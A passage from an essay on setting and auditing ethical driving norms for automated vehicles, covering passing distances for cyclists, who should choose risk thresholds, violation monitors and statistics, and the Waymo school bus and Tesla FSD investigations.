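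The UK government considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Small early fleets won't produce enough data for statistically significant results, local collision records are sometimes unreliable, and collision figures are available only after approval. These are good reasons not to make approval depend on a collision rate, but they don't apply to limits on behaviour such as passing distance, which an examiner can measure in a simulator or on a test track before approval. The government bases its principles on behaviours because it can test them at that stage, so it could also set numerical limits for some of those behaviours.

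### From a death rate to a limit on each pass

Under the EU rules, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, meaning the level of remaining risk that counts as good enough. It must take into account any available information on accidents, careful human driving and the state of the art. A footnote gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation, but manufacturers may use other measures.

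Even that figure doesn't by itself set a constraint on passing a cyclist. Suppose the car passes two cyclists an hour. If the engineers allot a tenth of the permitted deaths to these passes, the limit is one death per 200 million passes. If they allot half, the limit is one per 40 million, which permits five times as much danger to each cyclist under the same official figure. They then need a crash model to turn the limit into a distance and speed.

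### Legislatures and regulators

Legislatures and regulators seem best placed to set thresholds that protect other people. They answer to cyclists as well as car buyers, and their rules apply to every manufacturer, so a careful company doesn't lose customers to a competitor whose cars drive faster and more aggressively. People on the road would also know what to expect from any automated car.

However, regulators change rules slowly, so a badly chosen legal number could stay in force for years. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN experts plan at least two rounds of amendments to the new regulations, with final drafts due by January 2029, while a manufacturer can change its software far more often. This slow pace may be why the UN relies on safety cases. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that an authority or designated assessor reviews the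 manufacturer's case, and that the rules don't prescribe fixed test procedures. This approach adapts better to new designs but lets each manufacturer propose its own thresholds.

Regulators also have to weigh safety against other aims. The UK government chose a standard of safety "equivalent to" that of careful drivers, rather than a higher one, partly because it expected a higher standard to delay deployment and its safety benefits. That argument could be right, but checking it requires estimates of how long the delay would be and how many injuries it would cause.

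Rules can also cover some road users less thoroughly than others. ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, objected that the tests in the draft EU rules focused mainly on other vehicles and covered pedestrians and cyclists too little. At the UN, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user", as GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* reports. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group agreed to explore the proposal further. Anyone who adds up risk over "all road users" has to know who is included before choosing any weight.

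### Manufacturers

Manufacturers know best what their sensors can detect and how changing one limit affects the rest of the car's driving. They can also correct a bad threshold quickly. But their customers sit inside the car, so they may favor occupants over other road users. In 2016, Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, told *Car and Driver* that if only one person could certainly be saved, the car should "save the one in the car". Mercedes-Benz later retracted this and said that deciding for one person and against another was "not legally permissible in Germany".

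Naumov and Yew write the original policy as a limit of zero on the number of occupants that an action is *guaranteed* to kill beyond the unavoidable minimum. An action with a 99 percent chance of killing the passenger doesn't count toward this limit, so the limit would hardly ever matter. An engineer could limit the passenger's risk instead, but if no avoidable risk were allowed, the car could never swerve away from a cyclist when doing so put the passenger in even slightly more danger. Both rules are readings of the same sentence from the company, yet they would make the car behave very differently.

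The legal reason Mercedes-Benz gave for its retraction doesn't determine how much numerical weight a car passing a cyclist should give to its passenger's safety and time against the cyclist's risk. The episode suggests that manufacturers will drop a position when they think the law forbids it. If the law hadn't addressed the question, the company would have needed another reason to give up a policy that might appeal to buyers.

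### Owners and the ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes letting the user choose whose safety the car favours. A dial would run from altruistic, which favours other people, through impartial to egoistic, which favours the people on board. Human drivers already make such choices, and some people will gladly accept more risk to themselves to protect a child on the road. The dial would also make the user share responsibility for the result with the manufacturer.

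Letting owners choose the setting works badly for risks to other people. Suppose there are two owners, and each who picks the egoistic setting lowers their own risk by 1 unit and raises the other's by 2. Each does better by picking it, but if both do, both end up 1 unit worse off. Critics compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. A cyclist is in a still worse position, because they have no setting to choose. The EU rule on life outside the vehicle seems to exclude the egoistic settings, which leaves those from impartial to altruistic.

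Owners could reasonably choose among permissible options, such as whether the car takes the first safe gap or waits for a longer one. But a setting that let the passenger save twenty seconds by passing closer to other road users would put them at greater risk without giving them a say.

### The public

Surveys and deliberation could give cyclists a say, but both have problems. The Moral Machine's forced choices made people appear more willing to discriminate than they were. Even careful readers can also misreport survey results. In the book that Hölzer reviews, Paulo and Kirchmair conclude that most people want cars to protect the larger group. They cite Bigman and Gray's figures as 81.6 percent for saving more lives and 17.9 percent for equal treatment. Hölzer checked the supplementary data and found that the figures appear to be reversed.

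Paulo and Kirchmair support a method called collective reflective equilibrium in practice, which excludes biased preferences from surveys and then gives a policy more support the better it fits both public opinion and established moral theories. Hölzer objects that they largely leave open how to weigh public opinion against the theories. If the public accepts passes at 1.2 metres and most moral theories favour 1.5, the method doesn't determine which limit to use. Somebody also has to decide which preferences are too biased to include.

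The UK government commissioned six deliberative workshops in three places, where people discussed the phrase "careful and competent" before giving their views. Participants often found the phrase ambiguous but gave it moderate support. Their support grew once they understood that it meant better than average driving. One participant suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark.

Consulting people only on the wording of a norm leaves someone else to choose its numerical values. Workshop participants could instead compare specific thresholds, with estimates of the injuries and delays under each. For instance, they could choose between a limit that makes cars wait ten seconds longer per cyclist and one that allows one more serious injury a year in their city. The workshop would need reliable estimates and enough cyclists among the participants. Even then, a majority vote wouldn't justify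 putting any level of risk on a minority.

### People who did not consent to the risk

Passengers choose to ride in automated cars and owners choose to buy them, but a cyclist on the same road has not agreed to the risk these cars create. Requiring every cyclist's consent would end automated driving, and ordinary driving too, since human drivers also put risks on people who never agreed to them. The argument that cyclists accept traffic risk by using the road is weak when they have no other way to get to work.

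A better defence is that the arrangement benefits the cyclist too. That depends on how the risk changes for cyclists as a group, and a total can hide this. The EU rules define "unreasonable risk" as an increase in the *overall* risk to occupants and other road users, compared with manual driving. Take these invented figures for serious injuries per billion kilometres:

| | Occupants | People outside | Total |
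|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Automated driving | 20 | 50 | 70 |

The total falls by 30 percent, so the automated vehicles pass this test, although people outside them suffer 25 percent more injuries. Hölzer warns about this kind of shift. The separate EU rule on life outside the vehicle doesn't clearly prevent it, because that rule is part of the requirements for emergencies and the extra injuries could come from everyday passes.

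The sixth draft UK principle would do better. It would require vehicles to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". It can't be computed until the government lists the groups, chooses a baseline for each and says how large an increase is disproportionate. For people who didn't consent, the fairest reading is probably that any increase is disproportionate. That standard may be realistic. The UK government cites Waymo's figures from 56.7 million miles without a human driver, which show 82 percent fewer injury crashes with cyclists and 92 percent fewer with pedestrians than human drivers have.

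### Planning without choosing one moral theory

The people who might set these norms will disagree about morality as well as numbers. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to plan without first deciding which moral theory is right. It builds on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's hypothetical retrospection, which means imagining how a decision would look in hindsight under each possible outcome.

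Their program lists the possible outcomes of every policy, with probabilities. It then tests each outcome against the alternatives, one theory at a time. Under a given theory, an outcome of policy A counts against A if both of these are true:

- Some outcome of another policy, B, is better according to the theory.
- The theory also expected B to do better when the choice was made.

The second condition keeps bad luck from counting as a bad decision. A policy's "non-acceptability" is the probability of an outcome that counts against it, added up over all the theories. The program picks the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

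Kolker and colleagues test this on a case outside driving. Hal has lost his insulin and will probably die before his next delivery, but he could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who might then die. In a simple version, Hal dies with probability 0.84 if he waits. Under utilitarianism, stealing has the better expected outcome, so the outcomes in which he dies count against waiting. An absolute ban on theft counts against every outcome of stealing. Their method therefore scores waiting at 0.84 and stealing at 1.0, and the program selects waiting.

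In a larger version, the program is given Hal's interests, Carla's interests and the ban on theft, all ranked equally, and it selects a policy of stealing. If Carla's interests rank above Hal's and the ban is left out, Hal must wait, because any risk to Carla is impermissible. If Hal's rank above Carla's, any chance of saving Hal justifies the risk to Carla. The ranking, which is an input to the program, therefore determines who bears the risk. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice and ranking of theories to stakeholders, such as owners, regulators or affected people.

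The method could endanger the cyclist because its score counts how often an outcome looks wrong and ignores how bad the outcome is. Suppose one theory considers only the cyclist's safety, another considers only the passenger's time, and the two rank equally. Squeezing past has a 200-in-a-million chance of contact, and only contact counts against it, so it scores 0.0002. Following the cyclist is certain to delay the passenger, so it scores 1. The program picks the lower score and squeezes past. Ranking the cyclist's safety first prevents this, but then, as with any strict ranking, the program follows even when it could pass widely with only a tiny risk.

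A developer could instead treat delay as a non-moral cost, as Kolker and colleagues allow. The program then excludes policies whose expected cost is over a budget and picks the most acceptable of the rest. The car can follow for 40 seconds if the budget is 60 seconds but not if it is 30, even if every theory strongly favours following. The budget limits how much the car may be delayed by behaving well, and somebody has to set that limit too.

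The method keeps the theories separate, so a reviewer can see which one counted against a decision and why. It also returns the least objectionable policy when none satisfies every theory. But computing time probably grows exponentially, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. It may suit a panel reviewing a proposed passing rule better than a car choosing a trajectory.

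### What outsiders would need to see

Anyone who wants to contest these choices has to know what they are. The EU application form asks manufacturers to give the approval authority their acceptance criteria and an outline of the software, but it doesn't require them to publish either. The UK government left explainability out of its draft principles and plans to deal with it elsewhere.

For the car behind the cyclist, a useful public specification would contain at least:

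- **The quantity and how to measure it:** for example, the smallest gap between any part of the vehicle and any part of the rider or bicycle.
- **The threshold:** the required gap at each speed, and how often the car may fall short.
- **The trade-offs:** how many seconds the car will wait to lower the chance of contact by one in a million.
- **The exceptions:** when the car may cross the line, and what it does if every option breaks a limit.
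- **The evidence:** whose driving supplied the baseline, where, and which percentile became the limit.
- **The expected effects:** changes in risk for cyclists, pedestrians and occupants separately.
- **The decision:** who chose each number, whom they consulted and which alternatives they rejected.

Most of this information describes how the car behaves on public roads, so a manufacturer worried about trade secrets can publish it without releasing its code or training data. Because a learned policy may have no readable weight for delay, the manufacturer can instead test the car in a standard set of simulated scenes, vary the cyclist's speed and the length of the gap in oncoming traffic, and publish the resulting waiting times and passing distances.

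A cycling organisation could then make a specific complaint, for example that the recorded drivers came from a city with wide lanes, that a limit based on the closest 5 percent of passes is too low, or that the manufacturer allotted too much of its permitted risk to cyclists. At present it can complain only that the car came too close, and the manufacturer can reply that the distance was "appropriate".

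## How violations would be detected

If a manufacturer published a minimum passing distance, a cycling organisation could hold the manufacturer to it. Someone would still have to find the passes that were too close, and the evidence needed to detect violations differs from one norm to another.

One good recording can prove that a car ran a red light, but not that a fleet gives cyclists less room than it gives motorists. If the averages are 1.6 and 1.7 metres, every pass might satisfy a 1.5-metre limit, and the difference appears only over many trips. Showing that a car would have left more room for a different rider is even harder, because no recording of the drive contains that rider.

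| Possible violation | Evidence needed | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| The car ran a red light, or passed a cyclist at 0.9 metres | One good recording | A monitor, in the car or on stored logs |
| The fleet gives cyclists less room than motorists | Many comparable passes | Fleet statistics |
| The car would have given an adult more room than a child | The same scene with only the rider changed | Simulation |

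A monitor is a program that reads driving data and reports whether the car followed a formally stated rule. A monitor running in the car can save a recording as soon as it detects a violation. Engineers can also replay stored logs later, using slower but more accurate software, and check old drives against a new rule.

### How a monitor reaches a verdict

For each fraction of a second, a driving log typically holds the car's position and speed, plus the perception software's list of objects and their outlines. To check a rule about passing cyclists, a monitor could work like this:

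1. Find the moments when the car was level with a cyclist.
2. Calculate the gap between the two outlines at each of those moments.
3. Take the smallest gap and subtract 1.5 metres. (This is the robustness score from temporal logic.)
4. Allow for measurement error and return "kept", "broken" or "undecided".

If the smallest measured gap is 1.45 metres and the measurement could be off by 10 centimetres, the true gap is between 1.35 and 1.55 metres. The required minimum falls within that range, so the monitor returns "undecided" instead of reporting compliance or a violation that the measurement can't establish.

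A monitor can miss a breach or report one that never happened. When breaches are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct reports. Suppose a fleet makes a million passes and 1,000 of them are too close. A monitor that catches 95 percent of the close passes and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others reports 950 real breaches and 9,990 false ones. Fewer than one report in eleven is correct, and a person has to review them all.

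Tesla had this trouble with a cruder tool. It searched its records for words that people might use to describe a traffic violation, and the search returned many records that had nothing to do with one. In January, in a request for more time that NHTSA (2026) published, the company reported that 8,313 records still needed manual review. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the US regulator for vehicle safety.)

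Missed breaches are harder to count, because a reviewer has to look through passes that the monitor didn't flag. If the reviewer checks 300 of these at random and finds no breach, they can be 95 percent confident that at most 1 percent of the unflagged passes are breaches. With nearly a million unflagged passes, that could still mean almost 10,000 missed breaches.

A separate source of evidence can help estimate how many violations the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor finds 40 close passes on a street and a roadside camera finds 20, 10 of which the monitor also found. The monitor caught half of the passes the camera caught. If the two work independently, the monitor probably caught about half of all close passes, so the total is near 80. If fog causes both to miss the same passes, the real total is higher.

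### When the log is wrong

A monitor that relies on the car's own list of detected objects inherits every mistake in that list. If the perception software never detected a pedestrian, the monitor will not flag a violation even if the car passed too close to that person.

In March 2026, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* reported on crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in conditions such as glare. The investigators started with a handful of reported crashes and learned of more from Tesla's answers. In each of the additional crashes, the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. A monitor that used the software's own detections to check following distance would have had no vehicle to measure to. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could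 have led to under-reporting.

A close pass can be harder to detect than a crash, which damages the car. If the perception software misses the pass, the only evidence is the raw sensor data and the cyclist's memory.

Engineers can partly check a car's perception by keeping the raw camera images and laser scans and running a larger perception model over them afterwards. This finds objects that the car's own software missed, but not ones that its sensors didn't record. Recordings from equipment that the manufacturer doesn't control, such as a camera on a bicycle, bus or lamp post, are better evidence. NHTSA's research topics include refining a "ground truth trip recorder", a type of device that could provide an independent check on a car's logs.

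### How much clean driving is enough

Suppose a fleet has driven n million kilometres without a recorded violation. If violations occur independently at a rate of λ per million kilometres, the chance of seeing none is

P(none) = e^(−λn)

To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one per million kilometres, set λ to 1 and find the n that brings this chance down to 5 percent:

e^(−n) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 ≈ 3.0

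The fleet must drive about 3 million kilometres without a violation. If one violation occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million. If the monitor catches only half of all violations, the distance required without a detected violation doubles to 6 million, because the absence of detections is then weaker evidence that no violations occurred.

This isn't much driving for a large fleet. In October 2025, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles (3.2 million kilometres) a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Rarer harms take far more driving to measure. To show fewer than one death per ten million hours, the indicative figure in the EU rules, a fleet would need 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 30 km/h, that is 900 million kilometres, or more than five years at Waymo's pace. A manufacturer will have replaced its software many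 times by then, and the old kilometres are weak evidence about a new version unless the changes don't affect the risk.

Kilometres can also be the wrong unit for measuring violation rates. Waymo attributed 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 to one software fault, which made its cars drive past stopped school buses. At two million miles a week, that is roughly 0.5 citations per million kilometres, with an upper 95 percent confidence limit of 0.83. Judged by citations, a fleet with a known defect would therefore have met a limit of one violation per million kilometres.

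The rate per kilometre looks low because most kilometres contain no stopped school bus. Dividing violations by encounters with stopped buses would give a much higher rate, and NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered one. The equivalent for cyclists is violations per pass. Showing that fewer than one pass in 1,000 is too close takes about 3,000 passes with no violations.

### Patterns and changed scenes

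If passing distances typically vary by about 30 centimetres, around 140 passes of cyclists and 140 of motorists give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-centimetre difference in the average distance the vehicle leaves each group.

The difference is hard to interpret. Cyclists may ride more often on narrow streets, where the car has to pass everything closely. An analyst would have to compare passes on similar roads, at similar speeds and with similar oncoming traffic. Even then, some unrecorded factor might explain the difference.

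Simulation removes most of these doubts by changing one thing at a time. An engineer takes a recorded scene, replaces the image of an adult cyclist with that of a child in the same position and moving the same way, and runs the complete driving software on both versions. If the software has a random element, both versions need several runs. Suppose that over 200 pairs the car passes the child an average of 8 centimetres closer than the adult, and the differences have a standard deviation of about 30 centimetres. The standard error is 30/√200, or 2.1 centimetres, so the true average difference is probably between 4 and 12 centimetres. The road and the traffic can't explain the difference, because they were the same in both versions.

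Editing a scene to replace an adult with a child might change the car's behavior even if the car ignores age, because a perception network may react to an artificial-looking outline around the inserted child. A sensible control is to replace the adult with another adult of similar build and check that the behavior stays the same. Engineers should also alter the sensor data rather than the planner's list of objects. If the planner ignores age but the camera software detects children later than adults, a test of the planner alone won't reveal the difference.

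A measured difference in the car's behavior is not necessarily a violation. Most people would approve if the car left a child more room because children wobble. Someone therefore has to specify beforehand which differences are permissible and why.

Developers already use the same kind of reasoning to judge software fixes. Tesla analysed whether its updated system for detecting poor visibility would have affected the nine low-visibility incidents that NHTSA had identified. The update "may have affected" three of them. This is weak evidence for the update, because "affected" need not mean "prevented" and Tesla did the analysis itself. But it suggests that the update would have left most of the nine incidents unchanged.

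### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. This is one of the clearest traffic rules, but Waymo's robotaxis broke it repeatedly in 2025.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software had long included features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to clear the path. Both of the company's norms, "stay stopped for a school bus" and "don't obstruct a school bus", were reasonable, but in these situations the software wrongly gave the second priority over the first. The prediction update brought the norms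 into conflict without changing either one, so a developer would need to rerun the tests for every rule after any release, including rules the release wasn't meant to affect.

Waymo's own monitoring and the news media both found cases of its cars passing stopped school buses. The company's field monitoring picked up an event on 22 September, which Waymo later identified as the first known case. On the same date in Atlanta, a Waymo drove around a stopped bus near children who were getting off. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that a local television station, WXIA-TV, aired video of a Waymo going around a school bus that month. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report, and judged that earlier incidents were likely given how far the fleet had driven.

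The Austin school district had the best evidence because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. By late November, it had documented 19 cases and asked Waymo to stop operating while buses picked up and dropped off children, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA's head of defect investigations (Topka, 2025). The district said Waymo refused and that its cars were averaging 1.5 violations a week (*Waymo has a school bus problem*, Quartz).

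On 3 December, the regulator sent a long list of demands, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Besides the number of encounters, it asked for:

- how Waymo had learned of each incident
- video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation to 30 seconds after it
- the car's planned paths and its predictions of what others would do, synchronised with the video
- records of any help from remote staff
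- an explanation of the software's decision in each case

Ignoring such a request can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million. The list covers nearly everything needed to audit an ethical constraint, because it includes what the car detected and planned to do as well as what it did.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November so that they no longer prioritized avoiding obstruction over staying stopped. It filed the recall in December and reported no collisions. But the violations continued, and by January the district had counted 23 (Education Week, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

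The fix could not have been enough, because a remote worker's mistake can also lead a car to pass a school bus illegally. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one such case. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. If Waymo's log had then recorded the bus as inactive, a monitor reading the log would have found no violation, but the cameras on the bus didn't depend on the worker's answer.

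Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop, so human drivers break this rule too. Waymo's safety board looked at human violation rates before deciding on the recall. A fair comparison would measure Waymo's rate and the human rate per encounter, using the same cameras.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the school bus problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Both statements can be true, but schools close for the summer, so the months without citations are weaker evidence that the fix worked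 than they seem, unless Waymo says how many stopped buses its cars met.

### Tesla's traffic violations

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in private cars requires a driver to supervise it, so the driver may witness any violation. When NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, it had 58 incidents, 44 of them from drivers' complaints and the rest from crash reports and the media. They included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Cars had reportedly driven through red lights, turned into oncoming lanes and crossed double yellow lines while going straight. By December the number of complaints had risen to 62.

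These numbers can't give a violation rate because many drivers never complain, and some may complain about the wrong thing. But complaints can reveal a repeatable fault. Working with the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority, NHTSA established that several red-light incidents had happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. Tesla then took action to fix the problem there, but that doesn't show whether the software handles similar signals properly elsewhere.

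In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked for the miles driven with the software switched on, so that it could calculate the rate of violations. For each crash, it also asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to include how the software classified each signal and lane marking, whether the classification was correct, and whether it agreed with the map. A car that runs a red light may have classified the light as green, which is a fault in its perception, or classified it correctly and driven on anyway, which is a fault in its planning or in what its training rewarded. These faults look identical from outside the car, but the timeline distinguishes them.

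Tesla took months to answer. In January it asked for more time because it had three large requests to deal with at once, and in March NHTSA (2026) gave it until 13 April to describe its software changes. A manufacturer that had logged violations in a standard form from the start could presumably have answered much sooner.

Tesla's driverless robotaxis have no driver to report violations, so outsiders have to report them. In September 2026, a member of the public petitioned for an investigation into robotaxis speeding in active school zones and supplied links to three videos. NHTSA opened a review of the petition, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which covers about 1,000 vehicles.

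### Driverless cars at emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with police, firefighters and ambulances. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked emergency vehicles, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. First-responder leaders had warned about the problem. Leong (2026) reports in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* that, according to feedback from cities such as San Francisco and Austin, the fleets, particularly Waymo's, were "backsliding".

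The letter was blunt but much less precise than the school bus request. It named no company, gave no count of incidents and asked for no specific data. It directed developers to focus on fixing the problem and present their solutions at meetings by the end of the month. "Interfering" is also harder to measure than passing a stop arm. A monitor would need a threshold to determine whether, for example, delaying an ambulance by four seconds counts as interfering, and it would need data on where the ambulance was trying to go.

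The agency had already started on rules that might supply such thresholds. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, released the same day as the letter, lists work under way on national competency standards that can meet the legal requirement for objectivity.

### Reporting duties, recorders and police notices

Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The order does not cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, so the request to Waymo dealt separately with incidents that were "not reportable". It also would not cover a close pass of a cyclist.

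Reports can also come late or reveal little. Tesla did not report a fatal November 2023 crash until the following June, and it began work on its visibility update the day after filing the report. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, by Hill and Parkinson (2026), describes how redactions limit what the public can learn from the federal records. Senator Markey's office (2026) has complained to NHTSA of "dangerous gaps" in the agency's data collection.

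Many cars carry event data recorders, but these save only a short stretch of data around a crash or a similarly violent event. If a car passes too close to someone without touching them, an investigator depends on the manufacturer's own logs and on how long the company keeps them.

Since 1 July 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law can issue a notice to its manufacturer even if there was no crash, under rules described in California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The California Legislature's bill (2026) requires each notice to state the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the licence plate. The manufacturer normally has 72 hours to pass the notice on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the department then investigates and can restrict,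 suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company can't fix the problem.

The state also made one norm about emergencies easy to check. After receiving a message that marks off an area, a manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave and avoid that area, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A program can check compliance using only the time of the message, the time of the company's instruction and the positions of the cars.

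Texas put more weight on what operators do beforehand. Its 2026 rules require licensing and emergency response plans and strengthen oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Of the four tests of admissibility, the process test covers such a plan, whereas a Californian notice concerns one action.

| Mechanism | What triggers it | Would it reveal a 0.9-metre pass? |
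|---|---|---|
| Federal crash report | A reportable crash | No |
| Event data recorder | A crash or similar event | No |
| Californian police notice | An officer sees an apparent violation | Only if an officer is there and can judge the gap |
| Texan licence and emergency plan | Operating a fleet | Not by themselves |
| Federal information request | An investigation | Yes, if the request covers it and the logs exist |

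None of these methods would reveal that a fleet gives cyclists less room than motorists, unless an investigator thought to ask. Requiring operators to report passing distances for all cyclists, by road type, would fill that gap. It would cost little, since the cars already measure those distances.

### The ethical safety case

So far, investigators have mostly started with an incident and worked backwards. *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, by Menon and Alexander, proposes working forwards. Before release, the developer would write a structured argument that the vehicle behaves in a way that is ethically appropriate for where it operates, and will continue to. Each claim in the argument has to have evidence behind it. Applied to passing a cyclist, their template could look like this:

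| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The developers followed professional ethics | Audit records |
| They specified the vehicle's ethics adequately, in line with local law and norms | The traffic code, and consultation with cyclists |
| The design carries out that intention | A documented link from "protect cyclists" to a passing distance and a detection range |
| The vehicle meets the resulting requirements | Test results and monitor verdicts |
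| The developers identify and reduce conflicts with new or unexpected behaviour | Checks after every software release |

Menon and Alexander's most original claim is about design. UK law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, but several designs can meet that standard while distributing the risk differently. They therefore have the developer choose a "risk profile" and defend it. They describe ten, including ones that prioritize preventing the most likely harms, preventing catastrophes, or protecting a particular group.

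Two of the ten deal with fairness, and they can lead to cars that distribute risk differently. Suppose that human driving exposes cyclists to 10 units of risk and car occupants to 4, and that a developer can remove 4 units. "Fairness in improvement" takes 2 from each group, which leaves cyclists at 8 and occupants at 2. "Fairness in outcome" brings the levels closer together by taking all 4 from the cyclists, which leaves them at 6 and the occupants at 4. An engineer can make this choice without noticing it, but a risk profile must include the choice and the reason for it.

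The template allows selfish reasons, so a developer may write that it wants fewer accidents to protect its reputation. Menon and Alexander allow this deliberately so that the document records the real motive, and they expect such a justification to look weak beside the claim about social and ethical norms. Some of their examples would also be hard to reconcile with that claim. In one, the developers favour detecting and avoiding children over adults in a trolley-type situation. In Germany or the EU, an auditor would have to ask whether this breaks the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics.

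I'd expect the school bus fault to fall under the last claim in the table.

Waymo had intended both norms, and they came into conflict only after a change to the prediction system. A safety case written before August 2025 could have been sound at the time and wrong a month later, so an auditor would have to review it after each significant release.

Menon and Alexander mention that regulators might question such a case. Under the new UN rules, an authority or a designated assessor will review manufacturers' safety cases and could examine the ethical claims in the same review. But different claims need different reviewers. Engineers are needed to check whether the car meets its requirements, and they need access to raw sensor data because the verdicts of a company's own monitor may repeat the car's perception errors. Cyclists and pedestrians know at least as much as engineers about whether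 the specified ethics fit local norms. Neither group should depend on the manufacturer for future work.

Menon and Alexander propose a template but leave a working case study for later, so their paper doesn't show that the method catches bad designs. A well-organised argument can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. Menon and Alexander hope that being open about trade-offs will let people give informed consent to the risks they bear, but a cyclist who reads the document and objects still has to share the road with the car.

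### A record for the cyclist

Take an invented case in Britain. The automated car has passed the cyclist at 45 km/h, partly over the solid centre line, with no oncoming traffic in sight. The cyclist complains and sends in video from a handlebar camera. A complete record of the review could look like this:

| Part | Room for the cyclist | Solid line |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Leave enough room when passing | Do not cross, except to pass a cyclist riding at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less when the road is clear |
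| Measure | Smallest gap between any part of the car and any part of the rider or bicycle | Whether a tyre crossed the line, and the cyclist's speed |
| Threshold | 1.5 metres | 16 km/h |
| Data | Raw laser scans, processed again after the drive; the cyclist's video | Raw camera images and laser scans |
| Result | 1.38 metres, give or take 5 centimetres | A tyre crossed; the cyclist was riding at 16.5 km/h, give or take 1 |
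| Verdict | Broken, by 7 to 17 centimetres | Undecided |
| Reviewer | An assessor independent of the manufacturer | The same assessor |

The car's own log gave the gap as 1.52 metres, so the on-board monitor had recorded the rule as kept. The perception software had outlined the bicycle and the rider's body but left out an elbow. If it does this routinely, other passes the fleet logged at between 1.50 and 1.64 metres may also have been too close, and the assessor should have the manufacturer remeasure them all from the raw scans.
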